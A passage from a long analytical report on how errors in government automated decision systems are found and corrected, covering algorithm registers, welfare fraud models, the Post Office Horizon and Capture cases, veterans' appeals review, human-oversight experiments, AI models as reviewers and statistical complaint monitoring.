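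Dutch agencies have also counted some of their own systems, which gives an idea of what is missing. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 organisations. The other figures come from 2025 letters to parliament, published in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen.

| Organisation | Systems identified | In the register |
|---|---|---|
| 70 central government bodies (AI only, 2024) | 433 | About 22 (5%) |
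| Tax administration (2025) | 84 | 35 |
| Customs (2025) | 48 | 48 |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency (2025) | 38 | 9 |

The gaps make the problem look somewhat bigger than it is. Of the 433 AI systems, 167 were still experiments, and the tax administration expected never to use some of its algorithms. But the Court of Audit also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which spares them extra requirements, and most of the AI systems in its survey were in the "minimal risk" category.

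The Netherlands has no general legal duty to register algorithms. In Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the responsible minister said it was too early to introduce one, but asked government auditors to check whether the register was complete and accurate. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026) reported that entries were incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were being overlooked.

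Even heavy scrutiny of an agency doesn't guarantee that it registers its systems. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency, which pays the childcare allowance, has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of it, so that staff can offer them help. In 2025 the Court of Audit warned that staff who investigate benefit abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it.

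An entry in an algorithm register describes a system but doesn't test it. One summary in the Dutch Algorithm Register covers software that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. It lists the software as a decision tree based on fixed rules, in use, with a privacy assessment completed. It is useful for readers to know that the ranking exists, but the summary doesn't include how often it puts a dangerous provider near the bottom.

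### How reporters tested two welfare models

Reporters need a model itself or records of its results to find out how often it goes wrong or whom it flags. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, worked with *WIRED* and Dutch news outlets to obtain both for a model in Rotterdam. The city had used it from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model calculated each person's risk score from 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' opinions.

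The reporters had sent freedom of information requests to many European cities, and most refused to release anything so detailed. Rotterdam handed over the model and, apparently by accident, its training records, which covered about 12,700 people. The reporters could then create imaginary claimants, change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. In 2023 they reported that the model tended to give higher scores to women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch, and that it was poor at identifying people who had broken the rules.

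Rotterdam had already stopped using the model after outside reviewers criticised it. The city may have been more willing to release the model because there was no longer a working system to protect. If other cities think the same way, reporters will mostly get to test models that are no longer in use.

In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* investigated a model that selected parents for checks when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency would not release the model, so the reporters obtained data from another public body on about 6,000 people the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had chosen about 1,000 of them at random.

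The random cases showed how common mistakes were in each group. Without them, a high number of women investigated could simply have meant that women made more mistakes. The reporters concluded in 2024 that the model wrongly singled out women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others. Four years earlier, Sweden's national auditors had urged the same agency to continue introducing checks based on risk profiles for parental benefit, a related payment. Both could have been right, since the auditors were worried about incorrect payments and the reporters about who came under suspicion.

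Investigating government algorithms is slow. When the Dutch radio programme *Argos* asked for documents about the tax and benefits authorities' algorithms, the government released the first part in October 2022 and 14 more documents in September 2023, according to VATupdate's *Documents on the Use and Operation of the Tax and Customs Administration* (2023). An editor who must wait a year for documents has good reason to investigate a fraud model rather than a system that may be rounding down someone's rent.

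### Why agencies abandon systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and three colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They recorded the factors that seemed to have contributed to each pause or cancellation, often several per case.

Officials' doubts about whether the system worked came up most often, in about half of the cases. Criticism from campaigners, critical press coverage and legal action were also common. The officials' doubts are encouraging because they suggest that agencies drop some bad systems for practical reasons. But an agency may define "working" as saving money or catching fraud, and software that underpays people without their noticing can do well on both.

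In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Nari Johnson and colleagues analysed 40 cases in which companies or public bodies abandoned an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. They used recurring themes in accounts of the cases to identify six phases, which organisations could go through more than once. Someone discovers a problem, diagnoses its cause and publicises it. Discussion with the organisation follows, then a decision and the end of the algorithm. Small automated errors usually don't get past the first phase because nobody discovers them.

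Neither sample includes comparable systems that survived. If newspapers had criticised two-thirds of the cancelled systems and two-thirds of the systems that agencies kept, the criticism would not help predict cancellation. Both samples also depend on cases that left enough of a public trail for researchers to find, and an official who switches off a faulty spreadsheet leaves almost no trail.

### What incident databases inherit from the news

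Researchers often use incident databases to count failures across many systems. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in a 2021 paper, lets anyone submit a report for editors to review, and most of the reports are news articles. A similar database from the OECD uses software to find incidents in news coverage worldwide. Both are useful for learning how a particular kind of failure happens, but they are much less reliable for judging which failures are common.

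Suppose facial recognition causes 100 wrongful arrests and there are 5,000 faults in benefit calculations. If reporters cover 20 of the arrests and ten of the benefit faults, a database built from their articles will have 30 entries. Two-thirds of them will concern facial recognition, although it caused only 2 per cent of the incidents. Collecting more articles wouldn't fix this if they came from newspapers with the same interests.

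Trends have the same problem. If reporters double the share of incidents they cover, the number of entries will double even if the systems are no worse than before. Databases of AI incidents may also leave out rule-based software, which caused many of the benefit errors described earlier.

### Horizon and Capture

The British Post Office had problems with two accounting systems, but only Horizon became a national scandal. Branches began using Horizon in 1999, and it sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesses, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office decided whom to prosecute, but Horizon's figures largely determined who appeared to owe money.

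Credible criticism of Horizon came long before Parliament acted. *Computer Weekly* published subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and in 2019 the High Court found that errors in the system could cause false shortfalls. About 900 people had convictions based on Horizon evidence, according to Flinders, a journalist at *Computer Weekly*. After the ruling, appeal courts began to overturn convictions, but by the start of 2024 they had cleared only about a tenth of these people. That January, ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, and within days the government promised a law to exonerate the rest.

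The Act came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, and Scotland soon followed, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry records. It is an unusually clear example of correcting errors for a whole class of people at once. People cleared by the Act have received £156 million in compensation, according to a government announcement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

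Capture, an earlier program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000, could also produce false shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted some of its users. Former users drew public attention to it only after the Horizon drama. A compensation scheme opened on 29 October 2025 and had paid more than £8.5 million by the end of July 2026, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

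That scheme excludes people with convictions, who must instead apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for subpostmasters, objected to the exclusion in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 12th February 2026* (2026). In the same debate, the government said that, after so much time, it did not know who all the users were. It asked anyone affected to come forward, including relatives of those who had died. The scheme's success therefore depends on people, or their families, recognising an error from at least 26 years ago.

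There are reasons to treat the two groups differently. Parliament was overturning court verdicts without examining each case, which could clear some guilty people and weaken the independence of the courts. Parallel Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill Debate* records Labour's spokesperson saying that a Labour government "would never use this kind of action again". The spokesperson also pointed to at least a decade of investigations into Horizon, and Capture had nothing comparable. But Horizon was investigated partly because it had attracted attention for so long, and there will always be weaker evidence against a system that nobody investigates.

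### Does attention follow severity?

Horizon also led to far more known convictions than Capture, so it arguably deserved more attention. Robodebt, likewise, arguably deserved more than a fault that affected 73 people. Reporters and auditors can examine only a few systems, and it makes sense to start with those that ruin lives. If the most harmful systems usually get the most attention, the errors that go unnoticed may be mostly minor.

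The timing of the Horizon law is hard to reconcile with this. A television series made the government act faster in January 2024, although the subpostmasters' losses were no worse than in December 2023. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found a similar effect across about 5,000 natural disasters. The United States was less likely to send help when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news, even though that news had nothing to do with how badly the victims needed help. A comparable study of benefit errors could test whether agencies correct them faster when they come to light in a quiet news week.

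Still, evidence that chance affects attention doesn't prove that the worst cases escape it. Even if the press always found the worst systems, most of the harm could be elsewhere. For example, ten of 200 systems might have attracted scrutiny and cost people £50 million each. Those ten would account for 72 per cent of the harm if the other 190 cost people £1 million each, but only 34 per cent if the others cost £5 million each. In the second case, each of the ten would still do ten times as much harm as any of the others.

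To learn which of these is closer to the truth, researchers would need a full list of systems, including those whose owners would prefer not to register them. They could then pick systems at random, re-examine a sample of each one's decisions and estimate the losses. Sweden's survey of 112 automated processes suggests that such a list is feasible, at least for government systems. Interpreting the results would be harder, because one disastrous system could cause greater losses than a hundred mediocre ones. If only one of the 190 neglected systems were a disaster, a random sample of 30 would miss it 84 per cent of the time.

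## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Re-examining a sample of decisions only helps if reviewers can recognise the wrong ones. To test this, researchers need to compare reviewed decisions with similar unreviewed ones. An unusually large test comes from an American appeals board, where people rather than software make the decisions.

### A random test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

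The Board hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about disability payments and other benefits. Attorneys draft its rulings and judges sign them. A veteran who loses can appeal to a federal court, which can uphold the ruling, reverse it or send it back to the Board. In 1998 the Board began having a team of experienced attorneys read some of the drafts before the rulings went out and write to the judge when they found a legal error.

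According to Bascetta's (2005) testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), *VA Disability Benefits*, the Board chose every 20th draft of an original ruling and every 10th draft of a ruling on a case that the court had sent back.

This matters because researchers can never see the same draft's outcome both with and without a review. Suppose supervisors had instead picked the drafts that worried them, and that without a review the court would have sent back 30 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. If reviewers cut the 30 per cent to 20, they would have prevented a third of the returns, but the reviewed rulings would still have come back four times as often as the others. Taking every 20th draft avoids this problem because a draft's place in the queue should have nothing to do with its quality. The unreviewed rulings then show roughly what would have happened to the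 reviewed ones without a review.

The different sampling rates could still mislead a researcher who compares all reviewed rulings with all the others, rather than comparing them within each type of case. Suppose veterans appeal 8 per cent of 90,000 original rulings and 20 per cent of 10,000 returned cases. Even if the reviews had no effect, veterans would appeal 10.2 per cent of the reviewed rulings and 9.1 per cent of the others, because returned cases make up a larger share of the reviewed group.

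Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. They found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or the court sent cases back. They describe these estimates as precise, and a rough calculation supports this. If reviewers read about 30,000 of the drafts and veterans appealed about 8 per cent of all rulings, the margin of error on the difference would be around 0.3 percentage points. A programme that prevented one appeal in ten would have lowered the appeal rate by 0.8 points, a drop the researchers should have been able to detect.

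A veteran who wrongly wins has no reason to appeal, so comparing appeals can't show whether reviewers stopped mistaken awards. But if reviewers had turned many wrongful denials into awards, fewer veterans would have gone to court.

### How the Board could report 94 per cent accuracy

For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its rulings were accurate, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works. The Board reported 94 per cent accuracy in 2018, although it decided 62 per cent more cases that year than the year before.

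The accuracy rate was the share of sampled rulings in which the Board's own reviewers recorded no error, so it depended on what they counted as an error. Until 2002 they counted minor faults, such as bad grammar. GAO pointed out that this made the Board look less accurate than it was, and recommended counting only errors likely to make the court reverse a ruling or send it back. The Board agreed. The change was sensible, but it made the rate depend heavily on the reviewers' guesses about what the court would do.

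In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and David Marcus report that the VA's reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same rulings. The court reversed or sent back three-quarters of the appealed rulings that the reviewers had passed as free of error.

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), later testimony for GAO, explains that by then reviewers could tell the judge about an error only if it was "undebatable" and the head of the review office and most of its attorneys agreed on it. But about three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. Attorneys can nearly always debate whether an explanation is adequate, so a reviewer looking for undebatable errors will let many weak explanations through.

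The Board and its critics have quoted very different figures about its work, partly because they were measuring different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 94% accurate (2018) | Sampled rulings, judged by the Board's own reviewers |
| Over 92% not appealed (2023) | All the Board's rulings, including those that veterans won |
| Over 80% sent back at least in part (2019–2022) | Rulings that veterans appealed to the court |
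| 27% upheld (2022) | Appeals on which at least one of the court's judges ruled |

These figures can all be true. If veterans appeal 8 per cent of rulings and the court sends back 80 per cent of those, it sends back about 6 per cent of all the Board's rulings. That happens to match the 6 per cent that the Board counted as wrong in 2018, but the two sets of rulings can't be the same, because the reviewers missed most of the faults the court found. As with Medicare Advantage, appeals don't show how many of the rulings that veterans didn't appeal were wrong.

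Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because every error a reviewer recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board wanted to report. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, said its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been working to reduce errors. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the same researchers (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) argue that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

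The Board disputes that the cases the court sends back show serious mistakes. At a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing, *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, said most of these cases were in effect settlements between lawyers and no judge of the court had examined them. He said they brought law firms $45–50 million a year in fees but led to higher payments for relatively few veterans.

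Zachary Stolz, a partner at a firm that represents veterans, replied in written testimony that VA's lawyers have to agree that the Board made an error before such a settlement. His firm has an interest in the system. VA's lawyers might sometimes settle to save time, but it's hard to believe they would concede thousands of cases a year if the rulings were mostly sound. Still, Arnold's point means the court's figures are better evidence of poor reasoning than of veterans losing money they were owed.

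### What the auditors found in 2023

GAO's later review found that judges could ignore the reviewers. A judge who received a memo about an error could correct the error, ask the office to reconsider or do nothing. The Board didn't track which she chose, so it couldn't tell whether the errors its reviewers had found were still in the rulings that veterans received.

The accuracy rate itself also had problems. One official calculated it without written procedures, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined. In 2022, the most recent year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts on appeals under the newer of the Board's two procedures, which gives the 91.9 per cent accuracy rate the Board reported for these cases.

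The follow-up notes in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) show some progress. In December 2024 the Board adopted written procedures, renamed the figure its "quality assurance rate" and began requiring judges to say whether they would correct each error. By July 2025 most said they would. But this measures what judges say they will do, and only for errors that reviewers notice. The Board could learn much more by repeating Ho and colleagues' comparison to see whether reviewed rulings now do better in court. GAO also recommended that the Board study how consistently its judges decide similar cases. The Board objected that this could threaten the judges' independence, and the recommendation was still open in 2025.

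### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Laws on automated decisions usually call for an official to check a computer's work, rather than another person's as the Board's reviewers did. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are generally bad at this. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined from around the world, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He found that these documents rarely cite evidence that the official will improve the result.

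Green first objects that officials may be unable to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. An official who can't predict which parents will neglect a child is unlikely to know when a model has predicted wrongly. Explaining how the model works doesn't reliably help. In several of the experiments Green cites, explanations made people trust the model more even when it was wrong.

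Green's second objection is that if the law treats a human check as a safeguard, an agency can introduce a doubtful system and blame the person doing the check. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green thinks the chief and the software's suppliers bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use an unreliable system.

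Before agencies use a system, Green wants them to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human check works, and to publish the evidence for public review and approval. He does not want them to remove the official and let the algorithm decide alone.

The argument is convincing for predictions, which most of his evidence concerns, but weaker for the factual errors behind many wrong benefit payments. An official who has the payslips and a reason to look at them can see that Universal Credit has counted two months' wages in one month, without having to outperform a model.

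### What professionals do with a computer's advice

Researchers worry particularly about automation bias, which means following a computer's advice without checking it enough, and selective adherence, which means following the advice mainly when it fits what the person already believes.

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020), Amirhossein Kiani and colleagues tested how a computer's suggestions affected expert judgement. They asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer, with and without the suggestions. On average, the suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, but correct ones multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, while incorrect ones cut them by three-quarters. A pathologist with an even chance of diagnosing a case correctly unaided would have about an 81 per cent chance with a correct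 suggestion and a 20 per cent chance with an incorrect one.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The system was either programmed to be fair or left with a bias. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it.

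This looks like automation bias but may not be, because an earlier summary from EU Policy Lab (2024) says the participants "largely ignored AI advice". They could have followed the biased and fair systems equally often while rarely following either. Either way, the human check failed at its main task, because the participants didn't resist the biased recommendations any more than the fair ones.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments in which participants received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source.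 This pattern did not appear in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants.

The third experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal. The civil servants may have been more alert to discrimination than they would have been a few years earlier. If so, the result is weak evidence about offices where nobody has heard of a problem. The result could also mean that trained officials are less prone to this habit than the public.

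Studies of real work also find both too much trust in algorithms and frequent rejection of their advice. Green cites research in which London police judged about three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and in some places they have been harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. An agency that counted how often its staff disagreed with the computer might take those judges' decisions as proof that oversight was working.

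### How an experiment differs from a caseworker's day

In most of these experiments, people read short, tidy cases and knew that researchers were watching. They had no backlog, and nobody lost a home because of their mistakes. A caseworker may have dozens of files waiting and a manager who counts how many she closes, so she could easily do worse than the participants. Or she may do better, because she knows the benefit rules and can ring an employer when something looks odd.

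Researchers also usually include plenty of bad advice, since otherwise they would need thousands of cases to measure anything, whereas the computer in a benefit office might be right 99 times out of 100. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

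Looking for a hammer in a picture isn't much like reading a benefit file, so the 30 per cent figure isn't a reliable estimate for caseworkers. But caseworkers could well miss errors for the same reason. Someone who has approved 99 correct awards in a row has learned to expect the next one to be correct. If so, a reviewer who did well in a test full of mistakes would probably do worse at work, where mistakes are rarer.

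### When review helps

Some reviewers do catch errors. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by Daniel Ho, who also studied the veterans' board, reports a trial with food safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. The health department randomly chose half of its inspectors for about four months of peer review. They visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time.

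Ho then compared the two groups in over 28,000 ordinary inspections that staff carried out alone. Staff in the programme recorded 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and their results seemed to vary less between inspectors. The increase may partly be because they had become stricter, not more accurate, but the programme clearly affected their daily work.

The inspectors formed their own view before hearing a colleague's, and their disagreements didn't lower any published accuracy rate. The veterans' reviewers started from a finished draft, and any errors they recorded made their employer look bad.

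Having people decide first can also help when the advice comes from a computer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People relied less on wrong advice with these methods than when they were just shown an explanation. But they gave their lowest ratings to the methods that worked best, so an agency that let staff choose their own software might end up with a less effective design.

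Independent information matters at least as much. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a model to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had details from the call and the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. Green acknowledges this study as an exception. The study is also closer to a caseworker's job than most of the experiments are, because the staff were handling real calls and didn't know some scores were wrong.

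HMRC's child benefit pilot is evidence for the same conclusion, because the staff who cleared people before any payments stopped had payroll records as well as the airline data.

Reviewers' time limits how many errors they can catch. Ho and Marcus say a judge at the veterans' board had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, many with thousands of pages of evidence. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 80 to 96 minutes per case. Just to read a 2,000-page file in that time, a judge would have to get through more than 20 pages a minute. One of the judges told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." A second reader with the same quota would be under the same pressure.

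### AI systems as reviewers

An AI model can read 2,000 pages in a few minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for this work. To judge a model, an agency needs to know what share of the real errors it finds and what share of its warnings are false. The agency needs both figures because a model that flags every file will find every error without narrowing down which files to check.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and asked AI models to find them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about 21 per cent of the errors. Only about 6 per cent of its warnings matched a known error, though some of the others may have identified real errors that nobody had recorded.

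These rates are out of date, since the models of late 2026 are far better at checking long technical arguments, and a scientific paper is very different from a benefit file. The test is still worth copying. An agency could give a current model several hundred old files, some with known errors, and count the errors it finds and the false alarms it raises. The files should contain few errors, as real ones do, because when errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than true ones.

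People can help filter out a model's false warnings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, tested a model that looked for bugs in code. Human reviewers using the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

The tendency of AI models to make the same mistakes as each other may be harder to fix. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

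Suppose one model makes a million benefit decisions and gets 50,000 wrong. If a second model missed 5 per cent of those errors, 2,500 would remain. If it instead made the same mistake as the first in half of the wrong cases, at least 25,000 would remain, and the agency would see both models agree on those wrong decisions.

Different information may therefore be more useful than a different model. To have a chance of noticing what was wrong with Australia's benefit cancellations, a model would have needed the amended statute as well as the department's policy.

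## How oversight could grow with the number of decisions

As a system makes more decisions, correcting a systematic error takes more work, but the work of finding it need not grow much. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a year and a faulty rule gives the wrong result in one of every hundred. The pathway audit described earlier would probably find the fault with 7.5 staff-years of work. If officials then corrected the 100,000 decisions by hand, at half an hour each, they would need another 31 staff-years. If the volume doubled and the rules stayed the same, the audit would still take 7.5 staff-years, but the corrections would take more than 62. Correction can therefore keep up with volume only if software does most of it.

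### Pooling complaints

People who complain usually know only about their own case, but a few hundred complaints together can reveal a pattern. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test that compares each group's share of complaints with its share of everyone who deals with the system. The test flags a group once there is good evidence that its share of complaints is more than a chosen multiple of its share of people.

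Take their example of a factor of 1.75, and suppose that foster carers are 4 per cent of claimants. The test flags them if they seem to be sending in more than 7 per cent of complaints, which means they complain more than 1.75 times as often as the average claimant. Foster carers might simply complain more readily. But if they send in at most 25 per cent more complaints per harmful decision than average, they must suffer harm at least

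1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

times as often as the average claimant.

An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every new complaint, would sooner or later flag some group by chance. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method that works like a series of bets. Each group starts with a pot of an imaginary £1. Before each complaint arrives, the test bets part of each group's pot that the complaint will come from that group. For foster carers, the odds are set to be fair if they send in exactly 7 per cent of complaints. If their real share is 7 per cent or less, their pot isn't expected to grow, so a very large pot is strong evidence that the share is higher. With 50 groups, and a 5 per cent risk of wrongly flagging any of them, the test flags a group when its pot reaches £1,000.

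If foster carers really sent in 12 per cent of complaints, the best stake would increase the pot by 71 per cent with each of their complaints and reduce it by 5 per cent with each of the others. The pot would reach £1,000 after about 430 complaints. The real method would take somewhat longer because it has to learn the best stake as it goes. Doubling the number of groups to 100 would add only about 43 complaints. The number of complaints needed depends on the groups' shares, not on how many decisions the system makes. The British benefit tribunal receives 430 Universal Credit appeals in less than a week, though many have nothing to do with software.

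The researchers ran the betting method on past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With 29 groups and a factor of 2, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. But somebody had to know to look for myocarditis, and in this case doctors had already published case studies.

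Their other trial is closer to benefit decisions. They took about 183,000 refused mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated which applicants would have complained. Depending on who complained, the betting method needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints with a factor of 1.2, and 4,629 to 16,425 with a factor of 1.8. In the groups it flagged first, refusals that looked unjustified were 1.65 to 1.98 times as common as average. This is encouraging, but the complaints were simulated, so the trial doesn't show whether enough people would complain.

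The method fails when the people harmed don't complain. A group that suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to complain about it will send in its expected share of complaints. The method also misses errors that affect everyone equally. If Universal Credit underpaid every household by £5, complaints could rise without any group's share rising, so an agency would also have to track the total.

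Even a correct flag doesn't identify the cause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people were 46 per cent of the Australians whose benefits the authorities unlawfully cancelled after "must" became "may" in the law, but only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. If complaints had followed the same pattern, a test with 50 groups and a factor of 1.75 would have needed about 95 complaints, or one from every ten people affected. Investigators would first have asked why First Nations people lost payments so often, although the skipped legal step affected everyone whose payment the software cancelled.

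An agency could avoid part of this problem by grouping cases by decision pathway, since the mathematics works for any group whose share of the caseload is known. A flag would then point to a set of rules, and the agency wouldn't need to know anybody's ethnicity.

### A second system that checks every decision

An agency could also check every decision with a second rules engine or an AI model. Computing is cheap enough to do this at almost any volume, but someone has to review the decisions that the second system flags.

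Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million decisions are wrong. The second system catches 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct decisions. It produces

0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 true alarms and

0.02 × 9,990,000 = 199,800 false ones.

Only about 4 per cent of flagged decisions are errors, so staff would open 23 files for each error they found. To reduce this to two files, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.09 per cent of correct decisions.

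| Way of checking 10 million decisions | Files that staff read | Staff-years at two hours a file |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision by hand | 10,000,000 | 12,500 |
| Every alarm from the second system | 208,800 | 261 |
| 30 alarms from each of 200 pathways | 6,000 | 7.5 |
| 30 random decisions from each of 200 pathways | 6,000 | 7.5 |

The alarms become much more useful once somebody sorts them by pathway. If all 10,000 errors come from one pathway that handles 50,000 decisions, the second system will flag 9,800 of them, which is nearly 20 per cent of the pathway's decisions. On every other pathway it will flag 2 per cent. An analyst could see the difference without opening a file, and reading 30 of the flagged cases would show whether the decisions or the alarms were wrong. But if the errors are spread evenly over 200 pathways, the share of flagged cases rises only from 2 to about 2.1 per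 cent, and nobody will notice.

German tax offices already deal with alarms in these quantities. *Jahresbericht 2022*, the annual report of Bavaria's audit office (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, 2022), describes software that screens income tax returns. In 2020 the software screened nearly 5.3 million returns and produced more than 8 million flags, about 1,700 for each member of staff using it. Thirty-seven per cent of returns raised no flag and usually went through without anyone reading them. The tax administration didn't record how many flags changed the tax due or by how much, so it couldn't easily tell which rules were wasting staff time. The finance ministry replied that standard analyses had been available for years.

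The Bavarian filter checks mainly for lost revenue, so it may never flag a taxpayer who forgets to claim an expense. A benefit agency could just as easily build a checker that detects only overpayments.

A second system can also repeat the first one's mistakes, as a rules engine built from the Australian department's outdated policy would have. Having separate teams write the rules helps less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of the same program and ran a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

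Giving the second team the statute and withholding the agency's own policy probably helps more. Where the two sets of rules disagree, a lawyer can work out which is right. The number of disagreements depends on the number of rules, so this work doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but it has to be repeated whenever Parliament changes the law.

### Random review in German tax law

Germany requires something close to police-patrol oversight in its tax offices. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code, added in 2016, lets them use software to decide which returns need a closer look. If they do, officials must comprehensively review a "sufficient number" of randomly selected cases and check the cases the software flags. Officials must also be able to pick out cases themselves, and the tax authorities must regularly test whether the system is meeting its objectives. The law doesn't define a sufficient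 number or a comprehensive review.

The duty gives every tax return some chance of a full check, whether or not anyone has complained. It has worked badly where auditors have examined it. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), reports that the state first selected 3 per cent of cases, then lowered the share to 2 per cent from the 2018 tax year, in line with other states. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, 2 per cent is about 26,000 reviews.

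The auditors re-examined 488 of the randomly selected assessments and found faults in 60 per cent of them. Officials had set the tax too low by more than €184,000 and too high by almost €9,000. They had tried to establish the facts in only one case in five. Even when figures looked doubtful, they skipped simple checks, such as verifying the distance between home and work. The auditors saw no difference between these reviews, which were meant to be comprehensive, and ordinary ones, in which staff look only at what the software flags. The state tax office said it had since trained its staff and that most of the faulty reviews predated the training.

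In Bavaria, the tax administration's own inspectors criticised the handling of 34 per cent of 349 randomly selected cases between 2018 and 2020. The two states' figures come from different checks, so they don't show that Bavaria was better.

Reviews that miss errors do more damage here than in ordinary casework, because the tax authorities use the random cases to adjust the filter. If 10 per cent of the returns that the filter lets through are wrong, but reviewers spot only two-fifths of the errors, the sample will show an error rate of 4 per cent and make the filter look much better than it is.

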